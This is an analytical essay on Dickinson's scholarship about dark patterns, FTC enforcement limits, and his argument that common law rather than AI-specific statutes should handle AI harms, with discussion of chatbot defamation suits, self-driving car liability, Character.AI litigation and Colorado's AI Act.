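The insurance box is a weaker case of fraud because nothing on the page is untrue. The FTC could still argue that reasonable customers overlook the box and pay for something they did not choose. Neither test seems to apply to the newsletter button because, although it is rude, everyone understands what it does.

### Why Dickinson looks to private lawsuits

In *Privately Policing Dark Patterns*, Dickinson (2023) proposes that state courts define unlawful designs case by case, because persuasion and deception are hard to tell apart in advance and the techniques keep changing. A judge ruling afterward can look at the actual screen and its effect. Victims also know about scams that officials never hear of.

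In his 2024 article, Dickinson explains why the FTC cannot police online fraud alone. Consumers' reports of online fraud rose from 181,297 in 2019 to 397,735 in 2020, while the agency brought fewer than 200 consumer-protection actions in all of 2022, most of them unrelated to online scams. Dickinson calls the rise an explosion, which describes 2020 better than the years since. Reports peaked at 459,627 in 2021 and fell to 365,549 in 2022. The article gives two different totals for 2023, 358,882 and 377,920. Even if reports stay level, the agency can pursue only a tiny fraction of them.

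Private suits have their own obstacles. The FTC Act does not let consumers sue, although state consumer-protection statutes do. Dickinson identifies four kinds of scheme that escape private lawsuits and argues that the FTC should concentrate on them:

| Scheme | Why victims rarely sue | What the FTC can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fly-by-nighters | The seller is abroad or hides its identity | Work with foreign agencies and obtain records from US companies |
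| Nickel-and-dimers | Each loss is too small to pay for a lawyer | Sue regardless of the size of each loss |
| User-interface shapeshifters | Customers saw different screens, which hinders a class action | Demand evidence about every version before suing |
| Calculated arbitrators | The terms of service require individual arbitration | Sue anyway, since it never agreed to those terms |

Arbitration is the most widespread obstacle. Dickinson cites an estimate that arbitration agreements cover more than 60% of US online sales. The terms used by 78 of the hundred largest American companies also bar class actions.

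This division of labor is Dickinson's second choice. He would prefer statutes that award attorney's fees or fixed damages to consumers who win, and perhaps a ban on class-action waivers or on mandatory consumer arbitration, but he does not expect legislators to act. Most state consumer statutes already allow attorney's fees, although Dickinson says they are typically unavailable, so part of his preferred reform already exists and has not been enough.

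Arbitration also weakens his case for judge-made law. Courts can develop rules only from the disputes that reach them, and an arbitrator's decision sets no precedent. The FTC may stop more scams if it takes over the cases that private plaintiffs cannot bring, but state judges will still see few of the designs they are supposed to classify.

### The dispute over dark-pattern statutes

Legislators have meanwhile begun to regulate dark patterns by name. Under California's privacy statute, consent obtained through a dark pattern is not valid. The European Union's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The DETOUR Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2021, would have required large online companies to get each user's express consent before A/B testing.

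Supporters of such laws argue that waiting for courts takes too long. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) makes this point about European privacy law and suggests that amendments could help, for instance by letting people refuse tracking on all websites at once. But legislation can also be slow. The European Commission proposed a new regulation on electronic privacy in 2017 and announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Willis offers a second argument for such laws, that enforcers cannot be expected to prove how each person was misled when software shows every customer something different. The FTC has cited its limited resources as a reason to consider general rules on commercial surveillance.

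Dickinson replies with the distinction between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. Rules normally offer certainty in exchange for some inaccuracy, but he argues that a ban on a design technique would offer little certainty, because a company that obeyed it could still be liable under the general law of deception. Swindlers would switch to another trick or ignore the ban, and honest companies would lose useful tools, such as the tests Google uses to learn whether a new Gmail feature annoys people.

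Dickinson accepts narrow rules for practices with few good uses, such as negative-option marketing, in which a seller treats a customer's silence as consent to pay. He objects more strongly to broad bans. Some repeat the existing law of deception. Hurwitz (2020) had made a similar point about dark patterns, noting that some are outright fraud and others may already violate the FTC Act. Where the bans go further, Dickinson asks whether they would cover Netflix's automatic playing of the next episode or Duolingo's reminders to practice a language. In *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, he considers the EU's Digital Services Act vague and thinks it could prohibit truthful offers that are merely very persuasive, whereas Lechevalier (2024) describes the European framework as relatively precise. The Act's reach is narrower than Dickinson implies, because its article on interface design does not apply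 to practices already covered by the EU's older rules on unfair selling and data protection.

His two complaints are not entirely consistent, because the ban he quotes from California's regulations, on "substantially subverting or impairing user autonomy", is itself a broad standard that judges could refine case by case. The underlying disagreement about that ban is whether the law should protect people from pressure as well as deception. The newsletter button is fairly harmless, but an app that repeats the same request every day may wear a user down without misleading anyone. Dickinson would generally leave such choices to the consumer. His evidence that regulation does economic harm comes mostly from studies of privacy law, which found fewer new apps and more concentrated markets, rather than from studies of dark-pattern statutes.

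Specific statutes and rules also make it easier for the FTC to obtain refunds and penalties from companies that break them, an advantage Dickinson does not address. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its usual, quicker route to refunds in federal court. The FTC sued Amazon over its Prime subscriptions partly under a 2010 law on online negative-option sales, and in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty. Remedies matter to Dickinson's own proposal that the FTC pursue the small, widespread losses that victims cannot recover for themselves. He repeated it in a February 2025 essay for the magazine Law & Liberty, according to the University of Nebraska College of Law.

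### Consumers who learn

In *The Consumer Protection Paradox*, which the *Emory Law Journal* will publish in 2027, Dickinson and Justin Hurwitz raise a different objection to regulation. According to the abstract, posted by the consumer group Public Citizen, the law treats consumers' weaknesses as fixed, although people become more careful with experience. Rules that shield them from every manageable risk may therefore leave them more vulnerable in the long run. Small losses can serve as "tuition" if the customer can see what went wrong.

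The argument depends on the quality of that feedback. A shopper who returns the next day and finds the clock running again learns with little trouble that the deadline was false, but many shoppers may never return. Someone whose data a company sells may never connect the sale with the scam calls that follow. Dickinson and Hurwitz propose a matrix for choosing among responses. They think the law should let consumers learn where they can and try to restore feedback where it is poor, and they accept strong paternalism or outright prohibition where learning is implausible. That leaves more room for bans than the 2024 article did, since sellers can design schemes that victims never discover.

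## The case against special laws for AI, 2025 and 2026

In *Law Proofing the Future* (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*, 2026), Dickinson extends his objection to dark-pattern statutes to cover statutes written for any single new technology. He argues that innovation needs protection from hasty laws, whereas legislators often talk of "future proofing" the law against AI. In his view, the common law and broad statutes, such as the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices, can already deal with most of the harm AI does.

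### The elevator and the static common law

Dickinson argues that people have historically greeted new technology with wonder, come to fear it and then legislated. In 1854 Elisha Otis demonstrated his elevator brake in New York by having an assistant cut the rope while he stood on the platform. Passengers stayed nervous, and accidents led to lawsuits. Judges decided most of them under ordinary negligence law, asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislatures added detailed rules anyway. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning.

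These rules look silly now, but some statutes of the period also required safety clutches and automatic doors, which probably saved lives. Elevators became safe under both lawsuits and statutes, so their history cannot show that lawsuits alone would have been enough.

The theory behind the article comes largely from Richard Epstein, a libertarian legal scholar. In a 1980 article on the "static conception" of the common law, Epstein argued, using fraud as one example, that the basic rules of property, contract and tort should stay the same while society changes, because people can plan only if they know what the rules will be. In 2025 Epstein and Dickinson published the second edition of *The Law of Torts*, a treatise that Dickinson cites throughout the article for points of doctrine.

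Dickinson warns that the word "static" can mislead, because judges extend old rules to new facts. In 2007, for example, New York's highest court let a plaintiff sue over the taking of electronic data under a tort that had covered physical goods. He concedes that new technology "very often" requires legal innovation, though he mostly means working out how an existing rule applies.

### Defamation by chatbot

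Large language models sometimes produce false accusations. ChatGPT generated a statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. According to a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, Meta's model generated a statement that he was at the US Capitol riot on January 6, 2021. No person wrote either accusation, so there may seem to be nobody to sue.

Following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, Dickinson answers that defamation has never required a human author. The defendant must have published a false and damaging statement and, under modern law, must usually have been at least negligent. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia libel case about a telephone directory that printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

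He describes two ways an LLM's maker could be liable. The first is defective design, meaning the company could have used a better design that would have avoided the false statement. The second applies even to a well-designed model. The company is liable if it learns of a particular falsehood, has a chance to correct it and keeps publishing it, much as a property owner may be liable for leaving defamatory graffiti on a wall.

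Liability after notice is in tension with Dickinson's 2021 proposal, which spared platforms the burden of reviewing complaints, because an AI company would have to review them too. The difference is presumably that the falsehood comes from the AI company's own product rather than from a user.

*Walters v. OpenAI* was an early test of such claims. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge applied ordinary defamation law, as Dickinson recommends, and ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and had not believed the accusation. Walters could not show that OpenAI had been careless or that he had suffered any loss. He had not asked for a correction, so the case did not test whether OpenAI could be liable after being told of an error.

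The court decided the case under existing law, but the ruling also suggests that such cases are hard to win. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors, and Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. Few people defamed by a chatbot could afford to gather that evidence.

Starbuck had a stronger case, because he alleged that Meta had known of the error and failed to fix it. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias, so no court ruled on his claim. The legal scholar Marc Galanter observed in 1974 that companies that are often in court can settle the cases they might lose and fight the ones they expect to win, which gradually tilts precedent in their favor. The two AI cases fit this pattern but are too few to establish it. Dickinson worries a good deal about industry influence on legislatures and much less about this kind of influence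 on case law.

### A car that swerves at nothing

Dickinson thinks existing law can handle most accidents involving AI. A manufacturer is liable for a defective design or inadequate warnings, and a driver for careless use. His hard case is a self-driving car that swerves into another vehicle to avoid an obstacle its sensors have wrongly detected. The cause might be the code, the training data or an interaction between systems that nobody foresaw, and even a careful investigation may not identify which.

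One option is to leave the law unchanged, so that a victim who cannot prove the manufacturer did wrong recovers nothing from it. Dickinson would have private insurance cover such losses, as it already does for many car accidents and medical bills. He accepts that this can be harsh when everyone suspects a mistake but the system is too complex for the victim to prove one.

Strict liability would make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. American courts moved toward it for defective products in the mid-twentieth century because injured customers could rarely show what had gone wrong in a factory. The courts later moved back toward negligence for design defects, and a plaintiff now usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is difficult when the fault lies in a neural network. Some scholars would therefore drop this requirement for AI, or make manufacturers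 pay for every crash of an automated vehicle.

A third possibility is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It applies to accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone in the defendant's position has been careless. In the classic case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a passerby. In Dickinson's account, the defendant must then prove that it took adequate care, though in many states the doctrine only allows the jury to infer carelessness. He points to the lawsuits over Toyotas that accelerated without warning, in which a federal judge let the claims proceed although the plaintiff's expert could not identify a specific software bug. The doctrine works less well for a new technology, because nobody yet knows whether a phantom obstacle ordinarily means that an engineer was careless.

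The last option comes from the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, who would compare an AI system's record with the average for everyone doing the same task, human or machine, weighted by how much of the task each performs. Suppose human drivers cause 10 injuries per 10 million miles and automated cars cause 4. While humans drive 90% of the miles, the average is 9.4, and a system that causes 6 is reasonable. Once automated cars drive 90%, the average falls to 4.6 and the same system is negligent. A court would not have to examine the software, and the standard would tighten as the technology spread. But the victim of an inexplicable swerve would recover nothing if the car's overall record was good.

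Dickinson does not choose among these options and says that several could work in different contexts. The list supports his claim that judges have tools available. But the same victim gets nothing from the manufacturer under the first option and full damages under the second, and legislatures often make this sort of choice about who should bear the cost of a new technology. Until each state's high court has made that choice, manufacturers and victims will lack the predictability that Epstein valued.

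### Four dangers of special laws

In the second half of the article, Dickinson argues that a statute would probably be worse. He begins with what the economist Friedrich Hayek called the knowledge problem, which is that the information needed to plan for a whole society is scattered among its members and no central body can collect it. To regulate self-driving cars well, legislators would have to understand sensors and software, how much risk people in each place accept, and how local roads and weather affect driving. More data would not solve this, because people often do not know their own preferences until they have to choose. Dickinson, for example, did not know how much fire insurance he wanted until he bought a house.

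A jury deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable care needs some of the same information. Dickinson answers that a court looks back at one dispute with known facts, and that both sides have reason to produce evidence. This is an advantage in judging a particular crash, but a smaller one when a state supreme court adopts strict liability for every automated car in the state.

The second danger Dickinson sees is regulatory capture, and his main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy real-estate developer was backing a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass a bill before voters could approve it. They relied partly on language from industry lobbyists, which softened the requirements. Large companies could also absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Dickinson grants that the law expanded users' rights and that all this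 could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. Yet he concludes that the realistic alternative to the status quo is whatever Google might want. His example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because Google would hardly have chosen to give its users those rights.

He then argues that agencies cannot pursue every violation, so officials must choose among them, and may do so according to politics, publicity or their own careers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 shows how much discretion a statute can give them. Congress was thinking of hackers who broke into government and financial systems, but it also prohibited "exceeding authorized access", and in 1996 it extended the law to practically any computer connected to the internet. Some courts then applied it to employees who broke their employer's computer policy, so checking personal email at work might be a federal crime.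 The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police officer who had searched a license-plate database for private reasons.

The fourth danger is that special laws go out of date and stay in force. Agencies must complete so many analyses and reviews, and prepare for so many lawsuits, that a rule may be obsolete by the time they issue it and is then hard to replace. Dickinson therefore prefers broad standards, such as reasonable care, to precise rules. The computer-fraud statute is awkward evidence for this preference. It supports his warning about prosecutors better than his confidence in courts, because the trouble came from a vague phrase whose meaning judges took 35 years to settle.

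Dickinson argues that supporters of regulation commit the "nirvana fallacy", the economist Harold Demsetz's name for comparing an imperfect present with an ideal alternative. The warning applies equally to his own reliance on courts, because real courts are expensive to use and many disputes never reach a judgment.

### What he would have legislators do

Dickinson ends with four principles for lawmakers. They should default to general rules, asking which existing principle applies before they write a new one. They should admit how little they can foresee. They should give courts time to adapt the law case by case. Finally, they should let people introduce new technology without permission, with legal intervention once it causes harm, an approach the policy analyst Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation". Dickinson says legal change should be "rare, modest, and general", which leaves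 less room for change than his earlier concession, where he wrote "very often".

He had given more detailed advice in a September 2025 essay for Lawfare, written with Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) calls statutes "sticky" because businesses build compliance systems around them, and inertia then keeps even bad statutes in place. Their AI example is the use of computing-power thresholds to decide which models a law covers. Legislators in California and New York meant these thresholds to cover only the very largest models, but ordinary models soon exceed them.

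The essay recommends three devices for legislators who insist on acting. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. A sunrise clause delays the law's start until, for instance, the agency has staff who can evaluate the models it oversees. A retrospective review checks whether the law worked, using measures set in advance. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians have the patience for these devices, and conclude that doing nothing may be the best option.

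### Harms that come before the lawsuit

The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 when liability works better than regulation. Liability has the advantage when companies know more than regulators about the risks they create, which is Dickinson's point about knowledge. It works poorly if a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or would probably avoid being sued because nobody could trace the harm to it. Both problems could arise with AI. The law professor Gabriel Weil, who favors using tort law against catastrophic AI risk, argued in 2024 that ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster too large for any company to pay for. He proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster, so that developers would pay for the risk before a disaster happened. Private insurance, Dickinson's remedy for losses without fault, has a similar limit, because insurers cannot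 cover a loss that would bankrupt them.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislatures pass laws now whose restrictions would take effect automatically when a model reached a certain capability or AI had a certain effect, such as heavy job losses. For example, he suggests that lawmakers consider a point beyond which AI systems may not make their own biological agents in automated laboratories. His laws would grow stricter as AI advanced, whereas Dickinson and Frazier want laws that lapse. Lawmakers would still have to choose the triggers in advance, and triggers can quickly become outdated, as the computing thresholds show. A trigger tied to a demonstrated dangerous ability should last longer than one tied to computing power.

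Dickinson and Frazier reply to the objection that AI is different by arguing that courts have dealt with complex machinery, drugs and aircraft by adjusting what plaintiffs must prove. They would also accept narrow, temporary statutes on top of the common law for truly novel, systemic risks. This is a large concession, and it is hard to reconcile with the rule that legal responses should come after the harm. The disasters that worry Skladany are risks of this kind, and a statute against them is useful only if legislators pass it before anyone has been hurt. Dickinson and Frazier answer the complaint that courts are slow by saying that slowness is better than locking in a mistake.

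AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, test that answer. The Lawfare essay mentions them as a tool that legislators are regulating before anyone has learned enough about it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes existing law as struggling with the harms they cause. In Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, the family-law scholar Clare Huntington objects to treating them only as a product or only as a service, arguing that they are a new kind of relationship. If she is right, products liability has a more basic problem than delay, because it treats that relationship only as a product.

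The parents who sued Character.AI had only existing law to rely on. Megan Garcia brought the best-known case in Florida in 2024, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of the company's chatbots and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. That ruling was close to what Dickinson would have predicted. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Character.AI had by then barred minors from open-ended chats, but it was under pressure from legislators as well as plaintiffs.

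Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, disputes a different premise, that regulation and innovation must conflict. In a 2024 article she attributes Europe's lag behind the United States in technology mainly to fragmented markets, scarce venture capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and weaker recruitment of foreign talent, rather than to strict digital rules. Dickinson cites her article without directly answering this argument. But one of the privacy-law studies he relies on found that after Europe's data-protection regulation took effect, about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by half. The two findings are compatible, because a badly designed rule can do harm even if regulation is not the main reason that Europe has few large technology companies.

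### The fate of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act is one of Dickinson's examples of legislating without enough knowledge. It would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating unlawfully in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department supported the challenge. On April 27, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. The governor signed a replacement on May 14, and the original never took effect.

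Dickinson could fairly call the first act premature. But it was not very hard to undo, since the same legislature that passed it in 2024 replaced it two years later. Repeal may be easier before a law takes effect and companies build their systems around it.

The new law applies from January 1, 2027 to automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must tell people when they use such a system and, after an unfavorable decision, explain within 30 days what role it played. People can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider. The law gives them no new right to sue, but it determines how developers and the companies using their systems share fault in discrimination cases under existing law.

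Colorado's revised law is closer to what Dickinson wants in one respect, because existing discrimination law still determines what is wrongful. But Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the legislature removed the duty of care. That duty was a broad standard, the form of law Dickinson thinks lasts best. The legislature kept specific duties about notices and records, which are the kind of rules he expects to age worst.

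The dispute over how the state will apply the law supports some of Dickinson's other concerns. In October the attorney general's office responded to requests for more time by promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and its key words are undefined. Dickinson makes the same complaint about discretionary enforcement. The Chamber also acknowledged that the latest draft contained changes responding to earlier comments, so business was influencing the rules. But the Chamber was asking for later and lighter duties for companies in general, whereas in the capture Dickinson describes, large companies welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

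Small companies may still fare worse. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that Colorado's law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. California's new rules on automated decisions take effect the same day but exempt businesses that have less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the data of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households, and do not earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Those rules were issued under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which Dickinson himself uses as an example of capture.
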